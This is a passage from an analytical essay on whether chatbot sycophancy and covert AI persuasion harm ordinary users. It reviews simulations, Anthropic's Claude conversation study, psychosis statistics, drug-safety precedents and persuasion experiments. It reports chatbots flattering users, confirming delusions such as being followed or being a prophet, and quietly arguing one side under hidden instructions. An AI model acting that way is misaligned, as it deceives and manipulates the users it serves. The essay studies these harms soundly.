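3. With a fixed probability, called the sycophancy rate, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it must invent something. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
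4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds in favour of the side it supports by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so she goes from 50/50 to over 99% sure of something false once the wrong side has twelve more reports than the right one. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate.

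With an impartial chatbot, almost no users spiralled. Significantly more did at a sycophancy rate of 10%, and at 100% half of all users became convinced of the falsehood. The paper cites an estimate that real models have a sycophancy rate of 50% to 70%. Users spiral because when a user happens to voice the wrong opinion, the chatbot supports it, which makes her more likely to voice it again.

The threshold calculation did not account for the flattery pushing users in either direction. Some become certain of the truth and others of the falsehood, mostly because of luck in the first few rounds. At a sycophancy rate of 100%, users' average confidence stays at about 50%, even though nearly all of them have become certain one way or the other. A study that reported only the average would therefore find no effect.

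The researchers then restricted the chatbot to true facts but let it choose which one to report. This reduced the spirals but did not end them, and a sycophancy rate of 10% still produced more than an impartial chatbot did. This is because when the chatbot has two facts to choose from, at least one supports the false belief 64% of the time, so a sycophantic chatbot can give misleading evidence that often without lying. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time.

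Warning the user also helped, again without solving the problem. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how much. She spiralled less often than an unwarned user, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%. At higher rates the danger fell, because constant agreement was easy to recognise. The two versions of GPT-4o were a somewhat similar case, in that users quickly noticed the more blatant sycophancy. When the warned user talked to a factual chatbot, the risk was still higher than with an impartial one at sycophancy rates of 20% and above, perhaps because carefully chosen truths are harder to recognise as flattery than inventions are.

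The simulation shows that a person doesn't need to be ill or foolish to be misled in this way. It can't show how many real people are misled, because its numbers were chosen to be plausible, not measured. The simulated user starts undecided and learns about the subject only from the chatbot, whereas most people also have friends, newspapers and their own experience. Someone who started out 99.9% sure that she had not broken the world's encryption would hardly ever suggest that she had, so a flattering chatbot would mostly agree that she hadn't. The paper acknowledges that a stronger starting belief in the truth makes spirals rarer. The model therefore fits Brooks's theory less well than it fits the many questions on which people have no firm view.

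### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The largest study of this question using real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

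The study looked for what it calls disempowerment potential, which has three forms. In reality distortion, the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In value judgment distortion, the user hands moral judgments over to the chatbot. In action distortion, the chatbot takes over personal decisions, for instance by writing a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary:

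| Share of conversations | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For reality distortion, "mild" includes failing to correct a wrong statistic, "moderate" includes agreeing with questionable beliefs, and "severe" means confirming a delusion or supplying made-up information. In some severe cases, Claude told users over dozens of exchanges that they were right about being followed, or that they were prophets. Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with what users already believed, and rarely by inventing information. This partly supports Chandra and colleagues' warning that a factual chatbot could still mislead.

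Mild reality distortion was about twenty times as common as severe. This fits Rose's view that illness "comes in all sizes" and that severe cases are one end of a continuous range. It also suggests that chatbots' failures aren't limited to a few people in crisis. But the rates describe conversations, not people's beliefs. A false statistic that a chatbot leaves uncorrected may affect nobody, and a thousand of them might do less damage than one confirmed delusion.

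The researchers also looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as telling Claude "you've opened my eyes" or acting on the belief. They found such signs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%). Some of these users had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Sharma and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound because people can change their minds without telling a chatbot. Most of these users seemed to keep the false belief, and few expressed regret.

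User ratings did not help find the problem. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had above-average approval. So did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval was below average only when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed to go against their own values, such as sending a message it had written and regretting it. People can tell when a message they sent has gone badly, but someone who adopts a false belief thinks they have learned something. If ordinary users are mostly affected in this second way, complaints won't reveal it.

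In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Chatbots may be having more influence, but the researchers could not rule out a change in who was leaving ratings or in how willing people were to discuss personal matters.

The study has two large gaps as evidence about ordinary users. It examined each conversation separately and did not follow people from one to the next, so it can't show whether the mild cases were spread across millions of users or came repeatedly from a much smaller group. It also did not compare Claude users with people who did not use Claude, some of whom will have adopted the same beliefs from a friend or a video. The severe rate of 1 in 1,300 was measured for Claude in December 2025, so it provides little evidence about GPT-4o in the spring of that year.

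I wouldn't rely on any one of these studies alone, but together they make it hard to believe that flattery affects only people who were about to become ill. We still don't know whether it leaves ordinary users with lasting false beliefs.

### A trial that could tell the patterns apart

Researchers could find out by randomly assigning volunteers to a more flattering chatbot, a less flattering one or none, and asking everyone the same questions about their beliefs at the start, every few weeks, and again some months after the trial ended. The questions would cover, for example, how special people think their ideas are, how often they believe others are working against them, and how sure they are of various false claims. The month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT had roughly this design but did not ask about false beliefs.

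The results would need to include the share of people at every score, before and after, because each pattern would change the distribution differently. If the flattering chatbot moved everyone a little, the whole curve would shift, including the median. If it affected only a few people, the median would stay where it was and the upper end would grow. If a company had prevented the crises without removing the general influence, the median would move but there would be no scores at the far end. If the chatbot made people surer of whatever they already thought, as in the simulation, the average might not change even though the curve spread out in both directions.

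If the effect is general, a trial like this could be fairly small, because it would ask ordinary people what they believe. With about 400 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting the same shift by counting crises would take about 21,000 people per group, because the share of people in crisis would rise only from 0.135% to 0.256%.

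A large effect on 1% of people would be harder to find, because a group of 400 would include only about four affected people and the average would hardly move. If a trial of that size found no effect, that would be good evidence against a general shift, but not against a serious risk to a few people. Tracking individuals would help, because a jump of 2 standard deviations in one person stands out if people without a chatbot rarely change that much on the same questions.

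Researchers could run the trial without making a chatbot worse, by giving some volunteers the product as already sold and others a version trained to disagree more often.

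## How large can a harm be before routine statistics show it?

Until somebody runs a trial like that, evidence of harm to ordinary users has to come from figures that hospitals and governments already collect, such as the number of people diagnosed with psychosis each year. These figures can miss a very large harm if the same problem is already common without the suspected cause. Two well-known drug disasters show that this background rate affects whether a harm is noticed much more than the number of victims does.

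### Thalidomide and Vioxx

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. Many had phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. Phocomelia is otherwise so rare that most obstetricians would never have seen a case.

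William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, became suspicious after delivering a handful of badly malformed babies. In a letter to The Lancet in December 1961, he put the usual rate of birth defects at about 1.5% and the rate among babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide at almost 20%. The difference was large enough for one doctor to notice without national statistics.

Even so, thalidomide had been on sale for four years by then. In 1962 Helen Taussig, an American cardiologist who had investigated in Germany, described one reason for the delay. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had asked the mothers of affected children which drugs they had taken, and about 20% mentioned thalidomide. When he asked about it by name, the figure rose to about 50%. Many mothers had thought the drug too harmless to mention, and many psychiatric patients probably think the same of ChatGPT.

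The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was harder to catch because it raised the risk of heart attacks, which are already common among the older people who take arthritis drugs. Merck sold it from May 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of a trial called APPROVe. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people. Those taking Vioxx had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, and those taking the placebo had 0.78. The drug had nearly doubled the risk, but a doctor with 100 such patients would have seen less than one extra event a year.

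Merck already had a warning from an earlier trial, VIGOR, published in 2000. In that trial, 0.4% of patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk or naproxen lowered it, and Vioxx stayed on sale for almost four more years.

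David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and his colleagues estimated in The Lancet in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, roughly ten times the number of people thalidomide harmed worldwide. But Americans were having more than a million heart attacks a year, so Vioxx added only about 2% to the total. The death rate from coronary heart disease was also falling by several per cent a year for other reasons, so nobody could have found the effect of Vioxx by looking at national totals.

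Some chatbot-reinforced delusions are a little like phocomelia. Before 2022, hardly anyone believed they had woken a conscious being inside a chatbot, and a patient who believes this will usually name the chatbot. The delusion is still weaker evidence of a chatbot's harm than phocomelia was of a drug's, because someone who was becoming psychotic anyway might fix on ChatGPT. If chatbots also caused more divorces, depression or ordinary psychotic episodes, those harms would be more like the heart attacks, because they were already common.

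### Psychosis in a city of a million adults

We need the background rate of psychosis to see how large a rise would have to be to show up in routine statistics. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined the available studies and estimated that 26.6 in every 100,000 people aged 18 to 64 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, a city with a million people of that age would have about 266 new cases a year.

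The actual number would vary by chance. When cases are rare and occur independently, the standard deviation of the yearly count is about 16, the square root of the expected number. In most years the city would have between 234 and 298 cases, even if nothing about the city had changed.

Now suppose that chatbots cause psychosis in an extra 1 in 100,000 people a year, the stricter of Alexander's two estimates in Astral Codex Ten. The city's expected number of cases would rise from 266 to 276 a year, which is well within the usual range. Even after ten years, the 100 extra cases would put the total less than two standard deviations above the expected 2,660. At his looser estimate of 1 in 10,000, the city would have 100 extra cases every year. That is six standard deviations above the expected number, so somebody checking the figures would notice in the first year.

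The limit lies between these two. With about 46 extra cases, an increase of 17%, the city would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in a single year. So more than 40 additional people could become psychotic every year, and a competent statistician might reasonably report no increase.

This calculation also assumes that the city's normal rate is known precisely. If only the previous year were available for comparison, both counts would vary by chance, and the standard deviation of their difference would be 23. The world average would not help much either. Jongsma and colleagues give a range of 22.0 to 31.7 for their estimate, which would mean 220 to 317 cases in this city, and they found that rates differed greatly from place to place.

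### Larger populations and other trends

An obvious way to detect smaller harms is to count more people. The table applies the same calculation to a city, Ontario and the United States. The Ontario row uses the numbers of new diagnoses in *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder* (Myran, Pugliese and colleagues, 2025), which imply that about 9.4 million people were followed at a time. The other two rows use the international average.

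| Population | New cases expected in a year | Standard deviation by chance | Extra cases at 1 in 100,000 | Extra cases at 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City, 1 million people aged 18 to 64 | 266 | 16 | 10 | 100 |
| Ontario, about 9.4 million people aged 14 to 65 | About 10,200 | 101 | 94 | 940 |
| United States, about 200 million people aged 18 to 64 | About 53,200 | 231 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

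In the United States, chance variation would hardly obscure the harm. One extra case per 100,000 people would mean 2,000 more cases, almost nine standard deviations. But that would raise the national total by less than 4%, and many other things can change it by 4%.

The reported rate depends partly on how a health system counts cases. Ontario's rate of new diagnoses in the table is about four times the international average, but people there are probably not four times as likely to become psychotic. Jongsma and colleagues found that registers covering an entire health system reported two and a half times as much schizophrenia as studies that counted people when they first contacted a service. A country that improved its records could therefore appear to have an epidemic.

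Doctors also change the labels they use. In Ontario, the rate of new schizophrenia diagnoses fell by 27% between 2006 and 2022, while the rate for unspecified psychosis rose by 84%, from 30.0 to 55.1 per 100,000. The combined rate rose by only about 10%. Part of the rise in unspecified psychosis may have come from doctors choosing a vaguer diagnosis for similar patients, so that rate alone could exaggerate any real increase in illness.

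Unspecified psychosis was also the most common diagnosis among the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis described in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), accounting for eight of the 28. New chatbot cases in Ontario would therefore be most likely to appear in a category that had been growing by almost 4% a year since long before ChatGPT.

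Psychosis diagnoses were also rising among the young. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) describes a study of 12.2 million people in Ontario. Between 1997 and 2023, the yearly rate of new psychotic disorders rose by 60% among those aged 14 to 20, but was stable or fell among those aged 21 to 50. Daniel Myran, the lead author, says in *Psychosis soars in younger generations* that some of the increase may reflect better care and earlier diagnosis, but he also worries that younger generations may have been more exposed to causes of psychosis. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so it can't explain the long rise. However, anyone who compared teenagers in 2019 and 2025 would find more psychosis in 2025 and could easily blame chatbots.

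The pandemic makes such comparisons even harder. In *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Incidence of First Episode Psychosis*, Meyer, Azlan and colleagues (2022) counted 104 new patients in two London boroughs in the second half of 2019 and 158 in the second half of 2020, a 52% rise that is unlikely to be due to chance. They also screened the records of 60% more patients, so the rise could reflect more illness, more people reaching the service, or both. Studies cited in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on mental health and addictions-related visits* found that in Ontario, adult hospital stays for psychotic disorders rose by 9% during the pandemic and adolescent admissions for psychosis by 66%.

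ChatGPT was released in November 2022, when these pandemic effects may still have been fading. If psychosis rates were falling back to their earlier level, that fall could have hidden a rise caused by chatbots. Researchers who used 2019 as their baseline could instead blame chatbots for lingering pandemic effects.

### What cannabis research had that chatbot research lacks

Cannabis gives some idea of how hard it is to detect a harm in routine statistics, even when researchers have good reason to suspect a cause. Many studies have linked heavy cannabis use to psychosis, and Canada legalised the drug on a known date in October 2018. Yet early studies in Canada and the United States found no significant rise in psychotic disorders after legalisation. Myran and colleagues argue that these studies were too small to detect a change in such rare disorders. The studies also looked too soon, since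 people need time to start using more cannabis, become ill and get a diagnosis.

Ontario's totals would not have shown much either. The rate of new schizophrenia cases averaged 53.5 per 100,000 before the government began to loosen cannabis policy in late 2015, and 53.3 after legalisation. Myran and colleagues found a change only because they could link each person's medical records. This let them compare people who had been to an emergency department or hospital because of cannabis in the previous three years with everyone else.

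They then estimated the share of new schizophrenia cases that would disappear if nobody had such serious cannabis problems, assuming the link was causal. That share rose from 3.7% before the policy changed to 10.3% after legalisation. Assuming causation is a big step, because people who are becoming ill may use cannabis to cope, and the researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records. But if the estimate is roughly right, cannabis came to account for about a tenth of new schizophrenia cases while the overall rate stayed flat.

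Researchers can't use ordinary medical records to repeat this analysis for chatbots, because there are diagnostic codes for cannabis problems but none for heavy chatbot use. Researchers would have to ask patients how much they use chatbots or get that information from the companies.

### Has anyone found a rise since chatbots spread?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that checks national or emergency-department data for a rise in psychosis since chatbots became popular. The lack of a reported rise is therefore not evidence that none occurred.

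The closest studies searched patient records at Vanderbilt and Aarhus University, but both could find only patients whose notes mentioned AI or chatbots. Bergson and colleagues kept those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read their notes, which left 73 patients. Seventeen of them had used AI only for something unrelated to their illness, such as finding recipes.

The Vanderbilt study is more like Lenz's approach than a search of national totals. By looking for a distinctive clue, the researchers could find 28 patients among more than 200,000, far too few to show up in the total. But they did not compare total psychosis cases before and after chatbots spread, so they could not have detected a general rise.

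Bergson and colleagues say that their figure of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07%, but this comparison seems weak. Their Vanderbilt figure is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a weekly share of all users, whatever the cause of their symptoms. How close the two figures are therefore doesn't show whether either is right.

Ontario's records would allow a proper test. An extra 1 in 100,000 people would add about 94 cases a year to roughly 10,200, which is less than one standard deviation and too small to detect. An extra 1 in 10,000, the looser of Alexander's two estimates, would add 940, or 9%. Chance could not easily explain that increase, but the pandemic had an effect of the same size on adult hospital stays. Even at this higher rate, researchers would probably detect a change but disagree for years about its cause.

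Such a study would also leave out many of the people in the known cases, because it would count only new diagnoses. Myran and colleagues excluded anyone with a recorded diagnosis in the previous ten years, but about four in ten of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were not having their first episode. A chatbot that made existing patients worse would affect hospital admissions but not the number of new cases.

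The results would also arrive slowly. In February 2025, Myran and colleagues published data up to 2022. The Ontario study of younger generations, published in February 2026, used data up to 2023. On the same schedule, figures for spring 2025, when OpenAI was running the flattering versions of GPT-4o, would come out in early 2028.

The best chance of detecting a harm may be to look for a change in cases that matches the dates a model was in use. GG was ChatGPT's default model from late March to early August 2025, apart from the few days of HH. Pandemic effects and changes in diagnosis would be unlikely to rise and fall on those dates. Over four months the United States would normally have about 17,700 new cases, give or take 133, and chatbots would add about 670 if they caused one extra case per 100,000 people a year. Researchers would need monthly national data, corrected for seasonal variation.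 People often wait weeks or months before seeing a doctor, which would blur the dates. But this test could at least distinguish a sudden effect of one model from a slow trend.

### False alarms

A chatbot company has much fresher data than a hospital, and it could examine the conversations themselves. But when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than ill ones, as OpenAI explained in a footnote to its October 2025 figures.

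Suppose that 0.07% of a million users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else:

1. There are 700 users with real signs, and the classifier catches 665 of them.
2. Of the other 999,300 users, it wrongly flags 9,993.
3. It therefore flags 10,658 users in total, and only 6% of them have real signs.

Users without signs outnumber those with them by more than 1,400 to 1, so if the classifier wrongly flagged even 1 user in 100, most of its flags would be wrong. For at least half of the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 user in 1,500.

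A classifier's accuracy on a small test can therefore be misleading. The medical reference service epocrates describes a classifier that searched public chatbot conversations for mental health topics. In a hand check of 370 conversations, it had flagged 87% of the relevant ones and correctly left 95% of the others unflagged. About two-thirds of its flags were correct, which implies that roughly a tenth of the conversations were relevant. If it were equally accurate at detecting a condition that affected 0.07% of users, only about 1 flag in 100 would be correct.

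The company could correct for the errors if it knew exactly how common they were. In the example, it could calculate that nearly 10,000 of the flags should be false and recover the 700 real cases. But if the true error rate were 1.1% and the company thought it was 1%, the same correction would give about 1,760 cases, two and a half times the real number. If the true rate were 0.9%, it would give a negative number. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its numbers, and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. So a change from one year to the next could be due entirely to a new version of the classifier.

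False alarms are less of a problem when comparing two models at the same time with the same classifier. If one model doubled the number of users with real signs, the flags would rise from 10,658 to 11,316. This is only a 6% increase, but with a million users on each model it would be much larger than chance would explain. However, the models might also differ in how often they cause false alarms. A more flattering chatbot might encourage more science fiction, for example, and the classifier could mistake some of it for delusion.

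A second check could remove most of the false positives. If another classifier with the same accuracy examined all 10,658 flagged users, and its errors were independent of the first's, it would leave about 632 real cases and 100 false ones. But two language models would probably misjudge many of the same conversations. Having clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations would be a better check, though it raises questions about privacy.

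### Small changes in many people

The psychosis counts are at least of a condition that doctors try to diagnose. If a chatbot made ordinary people slightly surer of themselves or slightly more suspicious, there would be no cases to count, so researchers would have to measure a change in an average.

Statisticians use a rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them. The number is about 16 times the variance (the square of the standard deviation), divided by the square of the difference. The 16 comes from requiring the difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error. That 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for the usual 80% chance of detection. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result, because both groups vary, gives nearly 16.

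Suppose people rate how much they trust others on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25, and a chatbot lowers the average by one point. The variance is 625, so each group needs 16 × 625 ÷ 1² = 10,000 people. Because the difference is squared, the number falls quickly for larger effects and rises quickly for smaller ones:

| Change in the average | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
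| 5 points | 400 |
| 2 points | 2,500 |
| 1 point | 10,000 |
| Half a point | 40,000 |

By this rule, the month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT was too small to detect most subtle effects. It ended with 981 people divided among three versions of the chatbot, or about 330 for each. With groups of that size, it could reliably have detected a difference of about five and a half points between two versions but would usually have missed a difference of one or two.

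Researchers need fewer people if they question everyone before the trial as well as after it. People differ from each other much more than they change in a month, and adjusting for their first answers removes much of the variation between them. If the first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8, the trial would need about 3,600 people per group, instead of 10,000, to detect a one-point change.

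Ordinary opinion polls are much too small to detect a one-point change in average opinion. If a poll of 1,000 people asked the same question in two different years, the average would have to move by more than two points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Larger polls could detect a one-point change but couldn't show whether chatbots caused it, because elections, prices and news could also have changed people's opinions. To isolate the effect of chatbots, researchers need to assign them to people at random.

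A company that already runs A/B tests could easily find enough people for a trial, but it would have to ask them about their beliefs. A trial with 20,000 people would have included 1 in every 25,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in spring 2025.

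## Can an AI change many people's views without their noticing?

No company has published a trial that large, but researchers have run smaller ones in which chatbots or writing tools quietly favoured one side. The results seem to contradict each other unless we consider separately whether the influence changes people's views, whether the change lasts, and whether people know they were influenced.

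### Eight weeks with a quietly biased chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when a company secretly biases its chatbot. The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search and voice, much like ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving participants four weeks to get used to the platform, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

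For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing views on universal basic income, a policy under which the government pays everyone a regular, unconditional sum. The chatbot could do this only when a conversation touched on something like jobs, money or taxes, and at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Everyone else used the ordinary chatbot. The researchers assigned 632 of this second group to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey, which 514 of them took.

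Velez and colleagues chose this policy because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into many everyday conversations. They expected people to be easy to persuade about it.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
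| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Rise in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The hidden arguments changed support by an estimated one point, but the true effect could easily be zero, or it could be more than three points.

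The main obstacle was finding a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the subject, and it came up in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

The rarity of the hidden arguments only partly explains why they had less effect than the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did receive them moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to make the arguments received more than twice as many as those who gave it the fewest chances, but they did not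 change their minds any more.

The comparison is also a little unfair because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight after it ended, whereas participants might have read the hidden arguments weeks before the final survey. Among people who had a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of actually receiving the arguments was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open effect. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and these people were not a random group, so the figure is only a rough guide.

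In an earlier pilot on the same platform, the researchers tested hidden instructions in conversations where the subject did come up. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly instructed either to argue that social media was good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, about five times the effect of the main experiment.

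People whose chatbot was biased about basic income agreed slightly more than the control group that the platform was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The average would be the same if about one person in eight had given a rating one point higher and nobody else had noticed anything. The group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, but was slightly less keen to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

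Measured in standard deviations, participants' suspicion rose almost four times as much as their opinions moved, which should discourage a company from trying this. But the rise in suspicion was detectable only by comparison with a control group. A participant who found the chatbot a bit opinionated could not know that other people were using a version with different instructions. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so ordinary users might notice even less.

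### What a chatbot can do in an open argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI is when it has someone's full attention. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes with either an AI model or a person.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models moved ratings by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them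 by 21.3 pence.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive.

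This helps to explain why the hidden arguments about basic income had so little effect. A chatbot can't make 37 claims about basic income in a conversation about a household budget without the user wondering why. If AI persuades mainly by making many claims, that method is hard to use without people noticing.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and did not ask them to guess. They did ask whether the other party had lied or made things up, but the answers were almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). People may have known that someone was arguing with them without knowing which arguments to reject.

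Other experiments have also found that open persuasion works. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that seven leading models, tested on 19,145 people, were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Knowing that a message comes from an AI may not weaken its effect much. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinion by almost 10 points. Labelling the messages as written by an AI or a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the label.

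### Writing assistants that take a side

The best evidence that people can miss a substantial influence comes from a study of software that suggests text as they type. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer. These people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

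Some of the same researchers ran two follow-up experiments, on 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026). Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Their opinions moved towards the AI writing assistant's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The single open conversation about basic income moved people about as far, although the subjects and questions were different.

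Most participants did not realise that the assistant was biased or had influenced them, and many judged its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the effect.

One possible explanation is that people who have just written a paragraph in favour of something want their survey answers to match it. But opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions, so copying the assistant's words can't be the whole cause. Another possible explanation comes from *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study based on 19 interviews, which describes people who stop searching their own memories for ideas and instead react to the AI's suggestions. Even someone who rejects a suggestion has spent a moment thinking about the assistant's point rather than one of their own.

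Everyone in these experiments was already writing about the disputed subject, so the assistant had a chance to influence them that the chatbot in the eight-week study rarely had. The experiments also measured opinions in the same sitting, so they show that hidden influence can work at that moment. But most people don't often write about subjects like felons' voting rights.

Writing assistants can also distort public opinion without changing what the writer thinks. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), Röttger and colleagues found that AI help changed how writers' opinions came across to readers, and that writers preferred the AI's version even when they knew about the distortion.

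### The AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on Reddit users without their consent. They secretly posted AI-written comments, 1,783 by The Decoder's count, on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some of the AI accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

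The forum's users can give an award to a comment that changes their mind. By this measure, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to a draft of the results described in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

There are reasons to be cautious about that number. The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded those that users later deleted, which left 478. People who post on the forum are also asking others to change their minds, and an award given that day doesn't show what they believed a month later. The team decided not to publish the results after the forum's moderators and Reddit objected. No journal appears to have published them since, so other researchers can't check the full analysis.

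The experiment is better evidence about whether people notice AI influence. Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025) reports that nobody on the forum flagged the accounts as suspicious during the four months. Some users may have had private doubts, but the forum was full of people who enjoy finding holes in arguments, and its rules banned undisclosed AI. The moderators found out because the researchers told them, which someone using the same method to win an election would have no reason to do.

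### How long the effects last

Most of these effects shrink after the conversation ends. In the social media pilot, the shift of 0.17 standard deviations fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to between 0.06 and 0.08 over the following weeks. By about nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Velez and colleagues had planned to ask people about basic income again four weeks after the main experiment, but dropped the plan because the first effect was so small.

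Hackenburg and colleagues have the longest follow-up, contacting participants again five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared. The AI's 85% drop, from 12.9 points to 1.9, is large, but it is striking that a single conversation still had any effect after at least five months.

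People talk to chatbots often, so an effect that fades over several weeks could still persist if new conversations kept renewing it. The eight-week experiment found no sign in its weekly surveys that the effect built up over time. However, people in the hidden-argument group averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, so the experiment barely tested constant repetition.

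### How "delve" gave ChatGPT away

Researchers have detected one widespread effect of chatbots without anyone being hurt. Soon after ChatGPT came out, scientists began to use the word "delve" much more often. Writing "delve into" instead of "examine" doesn't make a paper worse, and the change led to no medical or legal complaints. Researchers found it by comparing the words in scientific papers with those in papers from earlier years.

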